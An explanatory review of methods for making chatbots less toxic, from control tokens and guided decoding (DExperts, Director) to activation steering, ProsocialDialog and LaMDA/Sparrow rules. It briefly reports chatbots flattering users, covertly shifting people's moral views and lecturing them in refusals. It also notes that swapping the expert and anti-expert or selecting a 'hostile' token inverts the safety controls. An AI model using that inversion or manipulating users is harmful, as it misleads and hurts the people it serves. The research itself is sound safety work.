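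The training stage seems to matter too. When Xu and colleagues added the "safe" token by fine-tuning the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, instead of training with it from the start, the share of flagged replies on Reddit openings fell only from 10.0% to 8.0%. Polite fine-tuning data contains few unsafe replies, so the network may have too few examples to learn how they differ from safe ones.

### Banned words and gendered words

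A simpler method is to ban offensive words during decoding. BlenderBot's beam search already discards partial replies that repeat a three-token sequence, and it can also discard those that contain a listed word. Xu and colleagues tried this with two word lists. The share of replies to Reddit openings that the classifier flagged fell from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with the other, while F1 on ConvAI2 hardly changed.

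Banning words achieves little because most of the flagged replies contained no listed word, as with the smallest BlenderBot. When a reply does contain one, the search picks the next most probable wording, which may express the same contempt in ordinary words. Xu and colleagues abandoned the approach for this reason.

They had more success with a control token for gendered words, such as "he" or "actress", which they tried on the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. Earlier work had linked gender bias to toxic language. This time they used a word list to label each training reply with one of four tokens, depending on whether it contained any male words and any female words. The finished chatbot always received the token for "neither".

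With the neutral token, the share of replies to Reddit openings that the classifier flagged fell from 10.0% to 5.3%, and the chatbot used about half as many gendered words. The same network's rate stayed between 8.6% and 9.8% with the other three tokens, so the improvement came from the request for neutral replies, not the extra training. Banning gendered words only reduced the rate to 9.4%. The comparison suggests that the token changes the content of the replies, perhaps by steering the network away from remarks about men and women, whereas a ban only changes the wording.

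Perplexity on ConvAI2 rose from 8.8 to 9.7, but judges split evenly on whether they would rather talk to this chatbot or plain BlenderBot. Xu and colleagues recommended including the control in any case. It didn't help against provocation, though, where the OK rate was 55.6%, compared with 55.0% for plain BlenderBot. They noted that the adversarial test was arguably the wrong one for a method meant to reduce gender bias. The method also covers only two genders and only the words on its list.

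### Changing the probabilities during decoding

Adding a control token requires more training, which was expensive for large models even in 2020. Several methods from that period left the model as it was and changed the probabilities of the next token while it wrote. They rest on a consequence of Bayes' rule:

P(next token | text, safe) ∝ P(next token | text) × P(safe | text, next token)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A network with control tokens learns the left-hand side directly. Guided decoding calculates it from the right-hand side. The unchanged model provides the first factor, and a separate guide provides the second by estimating whether the text will be safe if it continues with that token.

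Running a classifier on every candidate token would take far too long, because a model chooses among tens of thousands of them at every step. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called PPLM that adjusts the model's activations instead. A small classifier, with as little as a hundred-thousandth of the model's parameters, uses the activations to estimate how likely the text is to have the desired quality. PPLM then calculates how a slight change to each activation would alter that estimate, shifts the activations to raise it, and recomputes the token probabilities. PPLM is still slow because it can repeat these steps up to ten times for a single token.

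### RealToxicityPrompts

By 2020 there were enough of these methods to compare, so Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with equal numbers from four ranges of Perspective's toxicity score, and cut each sentence in half. A model has to continue the first half. About 22,000 of these openings are toxic on their own and 77,000 are not.

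Researchers usually generate 25 continuations of each opening and report two figures. The first is the toxicity score of the most toxic continuation, averaged over all openings. The second is the share of openings for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Both depend on the most toxic of 25 attempts, so they are much higher than they would be for a single reply.

GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic openings, and GPT-3, a far larger model, did so for 50%. Gehman and colleagues then tried six ways to make GPT-2 safer.

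| Method | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 88% | 48% |
| Control token | 84% | 44% |
| Banned words | 81% | 43% |
| Raising the probability of non-toxic words | 80% | 39% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |
| PPLM | 49% | 17% |

(The figures are the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation. The sixth attempt, further training on toxic text, was there for comparison and made GPT-2 worse.)

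The control token had little effect here. GPT-2 was trained to use it only after its original training, on a sample of about 150,000 documents. The result is therefore closer to the weak one Xu and colleagues got by fine-tuning BlenderBot than to the strong one they got by training with the token throughout.

PPLM has the best figures, but they probably overstate its advantage. It took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 for GPT-2 alone, so Gehman and colleagues sampled only 10 continuations per opening instead of 25, which gave PPLM fewer chances to produce a toxic one. If every non-toxic opening were equally risky, GPT-2's own 48% would fall to about 23% with 10 attempts. Openings vary in risk, so the true effect would be smaller, but it could account for a good part of PPLM's apparent advantage.

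No method reliably prevented toxic output. For 327 prompts, every model tested, including the detoxified ones, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or higher. Many of these prompts were themselves toxic, but some were harmless fragments that ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of".

### GeDi and DExperts

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses control tokens to guide a model that was never trained with them. A small language model learns one control token for toxic text and another for non-toxic text. At each step, the small model runs once with each control token, and each run gives a probability for every possible next token. Applying Bayes' rule to the two sets of probabilities gives the probability that the text would be non-toxic after each candidate. This takes two runs of the small model per step, whereas a classifier would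 need tens of thousands, one for each candidate.

This method took 0.095 seconds per token when a 345-million-parameter model guided the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, compared with 0.060 for GPT-2 alone and 3.116 for PPLM. People rated 100 samples from each system for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 3. The average toxicity rating fell from 1.45 to 1.17, and ratings of language quality did not fall.

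DExperts, from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, makes the comparison simpler still. It uses two guides, an "expert" fine-tuned on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had called toxic and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had. If P is the original model's probability for a token, P⁺ the expert's and P⁻ the anti-expert's, the new probability is

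P̃ ∝ P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α

The exponent α sets the strength of the guidance, and at α = 0 the model writes as it would without guidance. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose the text so far is "My neighbour is a complete" and only three words can follow.

| Next word | P | P⁺ | P⁻ | P⁺ / P⁻ | P̃ with α = 1 | P̃ with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
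| stranger | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.80 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| gentleman | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.33 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

For "idiot" at α = 1, the product is 0.50 × 0.33 = 0.17. The other two products are 0.54 and 0.47, and dividing all three products by their sum, 1.17, gives the new probabilities. The insult drops from the most likely word to the least likely. At α = 2 its probability falls almost to zero, but "gentleman" also overtakes "stranger", which was more likely under the original model. Text becomes less fluent as α rises because strong guidance starts to override the original model's predictions about which words fit. To limit this, DExperts chooses only from tokens that are already reasonably likely under the original model.

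Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They measured fluency by the perplexity of the finished text under a larger GPT-2. Lower perplexity means that the larger model assigns the text a higher probability, which suggests that the text is more fluent.

| Method | Openings with a toxic continuation | Perplexity of the text | Seconds per continuation |
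|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.33 |

PPLM made almost no difference to toxicity this time. Liu and colleagues had to retrain its classifier for the larger model, and the standard number of continuations gave it no advantage. GeDi reduced toxicity much more but made the text much less fluent. DExperts had the lowest toxicity and was about as fluent as the model with further training.

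Both the expert and the anti-expert contribute to that result. The expert alone still produced toxic text for 46.4% of openings, and using only the anti-expert hurt fluency more than using both. The two were trained on comments from the same sites, so the features typical of those sites cancel out in the ratio, leaving mostly the difference in toxicity.

DExperts also needed little data to adapt, as guides trained on only about 650 comments each reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. It needs only a model's output probabilities, so it works even when the model's activations are inaccessible. Applied to the smallest GPT-3 through OpenAI's public service, it reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

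Human raters saw a smaller benefit. When they compared pairs of single continuations, they judged DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, partly because most single continuations of a harmless opening are harmless anyway.

### A chatbot with its own classifier

These experiments had a model finish sentences from web pages. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) applied guided decoding to conversation and removed the need for a separate guide. The work, done at Meta, started from a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot trained only on Reddit.

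A language model normally ends in a layer, or head, that turns its activations into a probability for each possible next token. Director has a second head beside it, which estimates for each of those tokens whether the reply would still be acceptable with that token added. The two heads share the rest of the network. Training alternates between ordinary conversation, which teaches the first head, and messages labelled safe or unsafe, which teach the second. During decoding, the system multiplies the two results:

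P(next token) ∝ P_language × P_acceptable^γ

As with α in DExperts, an operator can change γ after training, and γ = 0 gives back the ordinary chatbot.

Arora and colleagues tested Director with toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, to which the original chatbot tended to respond in kind. A separate safety classifier classified 60.7% of the original chatbot's replies as safe, compared with 90.3% of Director's. Generating several replies and choosing the one a classifier rated best reached 74.6%, and FUDGE, which uses a separate classifier to score candidate tokens, reached 62.8%. Director took 0.32 seconds per reply, compared with 0.23 for the original chatbot and 1.99 for FUDGE. Its F1 on ConvAI2 was almost unchanged from the original chatbot's, so ordinary conversation did not seem to suffer.

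Human raters were stricter than the classifier, but they still judged 107 of 150 replies from Director safe (71%), compared with 54 from the original chatbot (36%). The replies were to hostile messages, where "calm" had made no measurable difference. One explanation is that Director learned from messages labelled for safety, including the adversarial conversations that Xu and colleagues had collected, and not from labels for style. But the toxic Wikipedia comments used in the test are single messages of a kind Director had also trained on, and Arora and colleagues did not report how it performed against a person who keeps probing for weaknesses.

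### DExperts in 2026

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, May 2026) repeated the DExperts experiment on the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, so its results confirm that the method works on the models of its time but don't show whether it works on newer ones.

On RealToxicityPrompts, Perspective rated 4.2% of GPT-2's continuations as toxic and none of those written with DExperts. Liu and colleagues' figure for GPT-2 is much higher, at 52%, because it counts the worst of 25 continuations instead of single ones. On ToxiGen, which mostly avoids slurs, 1.5% of the continuations with DExperts were rated toxic. Surana and colleagues describe this as a weakness against implicit hate, which is plausible because the anti-expert learned from openly toxic comments. But they did not test GPT-2 without DExperts on ToxiGen,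 so it is unclear how much DExperts reduced toxicity there. Perspective itself may also miss implicit hate.

They did not measure text quality either, but they lowered α from 2.0 to 1.5 after early output was repetitive and unnatural, which suggests that a higher α may reduce quality.

Their timings are less convincing. DExperts took about ten times as long as GPT-2 alone (2.0 seconds versus 0.2), whereas Liu and colleagues had found that it took two to four times as long. Running three models of equal size should take roughly three times the computation, so much of the tenfold delay probably comes from how they ran the models. They also report that DExperts took longer on hostile prompts, 3.2 seconds, and conclude that it does more work on difficult cases. But they allowed 30 tokens per continuation on ToxiGen and 20 on RealToxicityPrompts, and generating 50% more tokens would by itself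 raise the time from 2.0 seconds to 3.0.

Newer decoding methods try to look further ahead than the next token. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) uses a simpler statistical model to estimate how the rest of the text is likely to turn out. On RealToxicityPrompts, again with GPT-2, this method reduced the share of openings with a toxic continuation from 25.4% to 1.5%, while perplexity rose from 25.6 to 29.8.

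*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) identifies the lack of good guides as the main obstacle to using methods like DExperts in languages other than English. A common workaround is to translate the text into English, remove the toxic content and translate it back, but this can change the meaning and lose expressions that matter in the original culture.

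### Steering the activations of newer models

Recent work on larger models has returned to PPLM's idea of changing activations, but with much less computation. PPLM calculates a new adjustment for every token, whereas activation steering, the technique used in the 4chan experiments, uses a direction calculated once, in advance.

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that contribute most to toxic language in Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They collected toxic words from the model's own replies. Each word corresponds to a direction in the model's output, and they ranked the heads by how much of each head's activity could be reconstructed from those directions. They then reversed the sign of the top-ranked heads' output, so that the heads subtracted what they had been adding.

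Reversing 32 heads, about 3% of the total, cut the number of toxic replies to 66% of the original level on RealToxicityPrompts and to 49% on a set of prompts designed to provoke the model. With 32 randomly chosen heads, the figures were 113% and 95%, so the choice of heads matters. Heads are not perfectly specialised, though. When Basile and colleagues reversed the heads most associated with country names, the model got worse at naming countries and, more gradually, at answering other questions.

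Steering can also push a model towards refusing harmful requests, but this tends to produce curt, formulaic refusals. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, tried to keep the refusal and follow it with something useful. They computed two directions from the average activations of the model:

- The refusal direction is the difference between harmful requests that the model refuses and harmful requests that it answers. Both groups are harmful, so the difference should reflect refusal and not the subject matter.
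- The alternative direction is the difference between refusals that explain the danger and suggest a safe alternative and refusals of one bare sentence. Kwon and colleagues removed the part of it that overlaps with the refusal direction.

Before the model starts its reply, the system checks how closely the activations for the user's request align with the refusal direction, averaged over all layers. If the alignment is zero or negative, the model replies as usual. If it is positive, the system adds both directions at every step, with changing strengths. At token i of a reply that can have at most T tokens, they are

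refusal strength = r × (1 − √(i/T))
alternative strength = a × (1 + √(i/T))

where r and a are the starting values. A quarter of the way through, the push towards refusal has halved and the push towards an alternative has grown by half. The reply should therefore begin by declining and then move on to an explanation or a safer suggestion.

When to steer matters as much as how. In tests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one earlier method intervened on many harmless maths problems, and another missed many harmful requests. Kwon and colleagues report that their check separated harmful requests from harmless ones more consistently, and that both Llama 3.1 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave more constructive replies to harmful requests without becoming less useful on harmless ones. However, the check measures the model's own tendency to refuse, so a harmful request that does not trigger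 that tendency will pass without steering.

These tests used requests for help with harmful tasks. In toxic conversation, the user often makes a hateful remark that the chatbot should not endorse, without asking for anything it could refuse. The same approach might work with a direction for disagreeing politely, but Kwon and colleagues did not test one.

### Adjustable in both directions

These methods appeal to operators because their strength can be adjusted after training. Liu and colleagues found that as they raised α from 1.0 to 2.2, toxicity fell smoothly while fluency gradually declined. A children's tutor and a tool for writing crime novels could run on the same model with different settings. A safety layer's threshold is also adjustable, but the layer can only accept or reject a finished draft, whereas guided decoding can change the draft as the model writes it.

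The same adjustment can also make text more toxic. Liu and colleagues warned that people could use methods like theirs to generate hateful text automatically, and doing so would only require swapping the expert and the anti-expert. Control tokens build this risk into the chatbot itself, since a network that has learned "calm" from labelled styles has usually learned "hostile" as well, and anyone who downloads the chatbot can choose that token. In the adversarial test, judges put 40.6% of the replies written with the "hostile" token in the worst category, meaning they thought most people would consider them unsafe.

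## ProsocialDialog and its human-written rules of thumb

A chatbot that calmly sidesteps a hateful remark or changes the subject with a non sequitur gives the user no reason to reconsider. For *ProsocialDialog*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) collected conversations in which one speaker says something troubling and the other responds to it directly, drawing on a rule of thumb. This is a short statement of what is right or wrong in a situation, such as "It's wrong to mock people for their age." The aim is a prosocial reply, one that encourages the user to treat other people well. These rules concern the user's conduct, whereas some later systems had rules for the chatbot's conduct.

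### Writing the replies and the rules

GPT-3 drafted one speaker's troubling remarks from short descriptions of situations in earlier datasets on everyday ethics and social bias, and crowdworkers corrected the drafts. The workers wrote the other speaker's objections and supplied the rules of thumb behind them. GPT-3 then replied, and the workers responded again. This division of labour makes sense because a model trained on web text easily produces troubling remarks, so people do not have to invent them.

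The finished dataset has 58,137 dialogues and 331,362 utterances, so each speaker averages about three turns per dialogue. It contains 160,295 different rules of thumb.

Other workers labelled how much care the conversation called for at each of the first speaker's turns, and gave a one-sentence reason. There are 497,043 of these labels, exactly three for every second utterance. The three votes combine into a five-step scale:

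- *Casual* covers ordinary conversation.
- *Possibly needs caution*, *probably needs caution* and *needs caution* cover rude, biased or unethical remarks. The step depends on how many of the workers saw a problem.
- *Needs intervention* covers situations such as a medical emergency, in which the user needs help from a person.

The middle steps record disagreement that would be lost with a simple safe-or-unsafe label. The last step matters because a moral rule is not an adequate response to someone in danger.

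### From Canary's rule to Prost's reply

Kim and colleagues trained two models on the data. Canary reads a conversation and writes a safety label and one or more rules of thumb. Prost is a chatbot that writes its reply in the light of such a rule. If c is the conversation, r the rule and u the reply, the probability of a particular rule and reply together is

p(r, u | c) = p(r | c) × p(u | c, r)

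The first factor is the probability of the rule given the conversation. The second is the probability of the reply given both.

Take the user who remarked that they make fun of old people, who are gross. The outputs here are invented to show the procedure.

1. Canary reads the remark and writes "needs caution", followed by the rule "It's wrong to make fun of people because of their age."
2. Prost takes the remark and the rule as its input. It might ask what the user finds gross, and add that most people grow old and that being laughed at for it would hurt.
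3. If the user answers that it was only a joke, Canary reads the longer conversation and may write a different rule, perhaps about jokes that hurt people.

A safety classifier would produce the same label as Canary's first step, but that label contains nothing a chatbot could use in a reply. Canary also generates a rule of thumb, which the chatbot can use and developers can read to find out why a reply went wrong. Because Canary is a separate model, developers can also retrain it when standards change without retraining the chatbot.

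Prost's replies were more socially acceptable than those of the other chatbots and language models tested, including BlenderBot, both on ProsocialDialog and on conversations from other sources. The result on other conversations is better evidence, because a model trained on ProsocialDialog should do well on that dataset.

Kim and colleagues also gave Canary's rules to GPT-3 and to Instruct GPT-3, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Both models then wrote significantly more prosocial replies, although neither had been trained on the dataset. BlenderBot was only a comparison model, so the experiments don't show whether Canary's rules would have improved it.

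### Showing a model good replies

If a rule in the input can improve a reply, an example might too. Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with conversations from ProsocialDialog in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*. In in-context learning, a model picks up a pattern from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. When users find a new way to provoke a chatbot after its release, the developer can therefore add examples instead of collecting training data and retraining the model.

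For each new message, a search program picks the most similar conversations, usually ten, from 42,000 in ProsocialDialog. The system places them in front of the current conversation, and the model writes the next reply. A sexist remark should therefore bring up examples of people responding well to sexism. The best search method compared the meaning of whole conversations, while the others matched words or chose at random.

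Most of the tests used OPT, a family of openly released language models from Meta. Meade and colleagues compared the approach with three others on DiaSafety, a set of about 1,000 messages that tend to draw unsafe replies from chatbots. The first was fine-tuning on safe replies from ProsocialDialog and SaFeRDialogues, mixed with ordinary conversation. The second was Self-Debias, a decoding method that uses the model's own ability to recognize toxic language to avoid producing it. The third was Director, the chatbot with a built-in classifier, which, like fine-tuning, required training.

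| Version of OPT-6.7B | Safe, by classifier | Safe, by Perspective | Fits the conversation | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.8% | 74.4% | 88.0% | 42.9% |
| Ten retrieved examples | 77.6% | 89.3% | 87.0% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned on safe replies | 74.2% | 94.5% | 73.5% | 41.9% |
| Self-Debias | 67.2% | 85.3% | 85.4% | 51.8% |
| Director | 79.8% | 97.5% | 72.0% | 43.0% |

(The classifier is the one that Xu and colleagues trained on adversarial conversations. Another model judged whether each reply fitted the conversation. For the win rate, GPT-3.5 chose the more helpful, relevant, detailed and respectful of two replies.)

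On the classifier's scores, retrieved examples came within 2.3 points of Director, though the comparison may have favoured Director, which was trained on some of the same data as the classifier. On Perspective's scores, the examples did worse than both trained methods. Meade and colleagues suspect that Perspective wrongly flagged some replies, because it scored each reply without the message it answered, and a reply that argues against prejudice can look offensive on its own.

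Training made the chatbots safer, but their replies fitted the conversation less well. When a user claimed that Chinese people will cheat at anything, Director replied only that the user's opinion was quite wrong. The win rates support the same conclusion but are less reliable, because GPT-3.5 was asked to reward detail and retrieved examples tend to make replies longer.

Human judges also preferred the replies written with examples. In a test with the 30-billion-parameter OPT, three people compared each pair of replies to 150 messages from each dataset. On DiaSafety, they judged OPT with examples more prosocial than OPT without them in 56.7% of comparisons and less prosocial in 14.4%. They judged it more prosocial than BlenderBot 3, Meta's 2022 successor to BlenderBot, in 61.6% of comparisons and less prosocial in 11.3%, even though Meta had trained BlenderBot 3 on SaFeRDialogues.

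The one exception was engagingness on ProsocialDialog, where judges preferred plain OPT by 45.8% to 35.3%. With 150 messages, that gap could be chance, but it suggests the method may sometimes make a chatbot less engaging.

Further tests suggest that the models were copying a way of replying more than learning particular norms. Examples chosen at random also made replies safer, though less so than examples similar to the conversation at hand. Swapping the safe replies among the retrieved examples, so that an objection to one remark followed a different remark, did not worsen the results. A pool of only ten conversations still brought a substantial improvement.

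Some of the replies are badly reasoned. OPT responded to the claim about Chinese people by saying that "The Chinese are not all cheaters", but also that they wouldn't be cheating if the user stopped being so negative, which partly accepts the accusation. A safety score can't distinguish such a reply from a sound one.

Retrieved examples did not seem to harm ordinary conversation. On harmless dialogues, the share of safe replies from the 6.7-billion-parameter model rose from 83.2% to 89.9%, and a larger version's word overlap with human replies rose slightly. But replies became more alike, and the model has to process ten extra conversations each time, even when they are unnecessary. The tests also covered at most two exchanges, far fewer than a persistent user would attempt.

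Later methods use the input in other ways to make replies safer. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) groups Meade and colleagues' method with safety reminders in a chatbot's standing instructions, and relates both to models that reason before they answer. These models write their own context and then base their reply on it, much as Canary's rule comes before a reply.

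### When a reply moralises

A chatbot that answers with moral rules can easily sound like it is lecturing, and current assistants often do. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and classified how they worded their refusals. A model can refuse by citing company policy, which puts the responsibility on the company, or by calling the request wrong, which puts it on the user. Most of the models mainly called the request wrong. To soften their refusals, they mostly offered safer alternatives and seldom showed regard for the user's feelings.

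One feature Li and colleagues looked for in refusals was a broad moral principle not adapted to the user's situation. A rule of thumb becomes such a principle when a chatbot simply repeats it. The researchers warn that negative wording may make users feel shamed or provoked, especially on sensitive subjects, but they analysed the refusals and did not ask users how they felt. The study also used requests for harmful content, and an objection to a hateful remark might come across differently.

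In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 participants a question to put to a chatbot and a harmless or malicious reason for asking it, then collected 3,840 ratings of the answers. One of the researchers, Maarten Sap, had also worked on ProsocialDialog. Of the kinds of refusal, participants responded best to partial compliance, in which the chatbot gives general information, leaves out anything the user could act on and never openly refuses. It cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

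This is awkward for ProsocialDialog, whose replies are supposed to state an objection. But users' approval can't be the only standard, because participants liked full compliance best even when their assigned reason was malicious. Partial compliance also makes sense only when the user wants information, and someone who says that old people are gross hasn't asked for any.

Another approach is to train models to express concern without judgement. *ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) makes "non-judgmental" one of five qualities a reply should have, along with empathy, sensitivity, truthfulness and helpfulness. It cites counselling research in which telling people how to fix their behaviour provoked resistance, while working through the problem with them made them more willing to talk about change.

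Their method first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers, finds the parameters that changed most, and shifts the original model's parameters the opposite way. A second model then guides decoding:

P(next token) ∝ P_corrected × P_reward^(1/β)

P_corrected comes from the altered model, P_reward comes from the guide, and β controls the guide's influence. The formula resembles those for DExperts and Director, except that the guide also takes five weights, one for each quality, which add up to 1. An operator can therefore ask for more empathy or more truthfulness without retraining.

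When training the guide on one quality would make another worse, the procedure removes the conflicting part of the change. Banerjee and colleagues report strong gains on five safety benchmarks. Shifting parameters in the first stage makes harmful text less likely but can't rule it out, although they describe that stage as a hard constraint.

A chatbot's moralising may influence users as well as irritate them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgement and four with one without such instructions. The first chatbot shifted their judgements considerably, towards strictness or leniency as instructed, and the effect had grown two weeks later. The second had no effect. Participants found the two equally likable and did not notice that one was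 trying to persuade them. The sample is small, and a chatbot told to persuade differs from one that objects in passing. Still, the result suggests that a prosocial reply could do some good, and that a chatbot with bad rules could do lasting harm.

Some users also ask chatbots to judge them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes long conversations in which people sought an AI's permission for their spending, dating and career choices. The AI told them what they "must" do without asking what they valued, and many adopted its standards. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) tested four models with everyday conflicts, and none declined to respond. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit opinion about 65% of the time, while the other three more often offered a perspective without a verdict.

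A chatbot can also do harm by never criticizing the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examines chatbots that endorse whatever the user has done. Its tests include 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts, the forum had decided that they were. A chatbot that takes the writer's side in these cases has the same habit of agreeing as BlenderBot, though the conversations are more polite.

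### Whose rules

That forum's verdict is a norm, as is every rule in ProsocialDialog. Kim and colleagues asked whose idea of prosocial behaviour their data represents and reported their workers' demographics. Meade and colleagues cautioned that the example conversations may not suit every culture and noted that all the judges in their human evaluation were North American. Using more workers from the same place would make the rules a more accurate record of that place's norms, but not of norms elsewhere.

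The organisers of a 2025 competition gave entrants three English datasets for training safety classifiers (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*). ProsocialDialog supplied 120,000 of the 213,300 training utterances, and the rest came from the conversations in the 2019 and 2020 attacks on classifiers and chatbots. The organisers also provided machine translations into seven languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

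The score was the chance that a classifier rates a random unsafe reply as riskier than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On general harms in several languages, the best entry scored 0.965, compared with 0.810 for a small version of Llama Guard 3 that had not been trained on this data. On a test based on the customs and laws of 50 countries, the same entry scored 0.483 and Llama Guard scored 0.513.

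The scores don't really support Mendonça and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning may have made the entrants' models lose knowledge of cultural differences. With 437 examples in the cultural test, random guessing could easily score 0.05 above or below 0.5, so Llama Guard showed no cultural knowledge that fine-tuning could have erased. The labels may also be part of the problem, since GPT-4o decided which replies broke a norm and a single graduate student checked its decisions. Still, the contrast between the two tests is large. Translation seems to extend a classifier's ability to detect threats and hatred to other languages, while local customs need their own data.

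People checking the test conversations found that GPT-4o mini had made translation errors that affected whether a reply was safe. The organisers then retranslated the test with a larger model, but the training data, including ProsocialDialog, kept GPT-4o mini's translations.

*NormGenesis* (2025) builds dialogues around the norms of each culture instead. It has 10,800 items, divided equally among English, Chinese and Korean. The speakers follow a norm in a third of them, someone breaks one in another third, and in the rest someone breaks a norm and then repairs the damage. Experts checked the labels for speakers' reactions, but language models wrote most of the material, so the norms depend partly on what the models had already learned about each culture. Sorting norms by language also leaves out disagreement among speakers of the same language, which ProsocialDialog's caution labels at least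 record.

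## LaMDA and Sparrow

The rules of thumb in ProsocialDialog concern how users should treat other people, whereas two systems from 2022, LaMDA from Google and Sparrow from its sister company DeepMind, started from rules for the chatbot itself. For both, researchers wrote the rules, other people judged the chatbot's replies against them, and the judgements became training data.

### LaMDA's safety objectives

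LaMDA is an open-domain chatbot that Google pretrained on 1.56 trillion words of public conversations and web text. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe versions with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters. Starting from Google's published AI principles, the research team worked out what safety should mean for a chatbot and listed things that LaMDA should never say. The list has 22 entries in three groups:

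- *Risks of harm* include instructions for violence, obscenity, and medical or financial advice.
- *Unjust impacts on people* include slurs, stereotypes and comparing a group of people to animals or a disease.
- *Misinformation* includes conspiracy theories and claims that contradict expert consensus. This group also rules out taking sides for or against a political candidate.

To collect replies to judge, the team had people hold about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, each with five to ten exchanges. In some they talked about whatever they liked, in others they raised a subject they considered sensitive, and in the rest they tried to provoke a violation of the safety objectives. Three crowdworkers checked each of the 48,348 replies. A reply counted as safe only if, for every objective, at least two of them said it was not a violation, and about 13.5% of the replies failed this test.

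### One model that writes and scores

The safety layers of 2020 needed a second network to check the chatbot's drafts. LaMDA checks its own. Some of its fine-tuning examples contain a conversation and a reply, and teach the model to write. Others add the name of a quality, such as "unsafe", and a rating of 0 or 1, and teach it to predict the rating. In use, the system works as follows:

1. LaMDA generates several candidate replies.
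2. It computes the probability that each one would get a good safety rating. This is cheap because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply, so it only has to process a few more tokens.
3. The system drops every candidate whose safety score falls below a threshold.
4. It ranks the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting) and sends the user the best one.

When one of LaMDA's drafts is bad, the user therefore gets another reply to the same message, whereas BlenderBot's safety layer would have changed the subject. Thoppilan and colleagues also used the scores to filter training data. They scored 2.5 million turns of conversation from the pretraining data, kept the best 800,000, and fine-tuned LaMDA on those.

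The table shows the share of replies that crowdworkers judged safe in a test with 1,458 turns from adversarial conversations.

| Parameters | Pretrained only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 84.8% | 93.8% |
| 8 billion | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| 137 billion | 88.0% | 95.2% |

For the largest LaMDA model, fine-tuning cut the share of unsafe replies from 12.0% to 4.8%. Size mattered much less, and the smallest fine-tuned model was safer than a pretrained model almost 70 times as large. Thoppilan and colleagues concluded that size helps once a model has had safety training, but the 1.4-point gap between the smallest and largest fine-tuned models is within the margin of error for a test of this size.

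Fine-tuning LaMDA on quality and safety ratings together made its replies more interesting. Crowdworkers found 25.7% of the largest model's replies interesting, compared with 15.8% before fine-tuning. The results don't show what effect safety training would have had by itself.

Fine-tuning improved some of LaMDA's replies but made others worse. When asked how to get rid of homeless people, the pretrained model suggested sending them to war, while the fine-tuned model answered that some people will always have bad luck and that the user could offer to help. But when a user mentioned feeling depressed, the pretrained model ended its advice by suggesting a psychiatrist, while the fine-tuned model suggested watching stand-up comedy and forgetting about it. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fine-tuned model's replies are still problematic.

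*LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications* describes the single safety score as a key limitation. Crowdworkers judged each safety objective separately, but training merged their answers into one label, so an operator could not treat medical advice more strictly than swearing.

### Sparrow's 23 rules

Sparrow keeps the rules separate. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, built it from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Its main purpose is to answer questions, and it can search Google and show the user an excerpt that supports its answer. It has 23 rules:

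- Two on stereotypes, one of which covers subtle slights against marginalised groups.
- Five on hate and harassment, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening."
- Four on posing as a human. Sparrow must not claim a body, a life history or feelings, and another rule reads "Do not build a relationship to the user."
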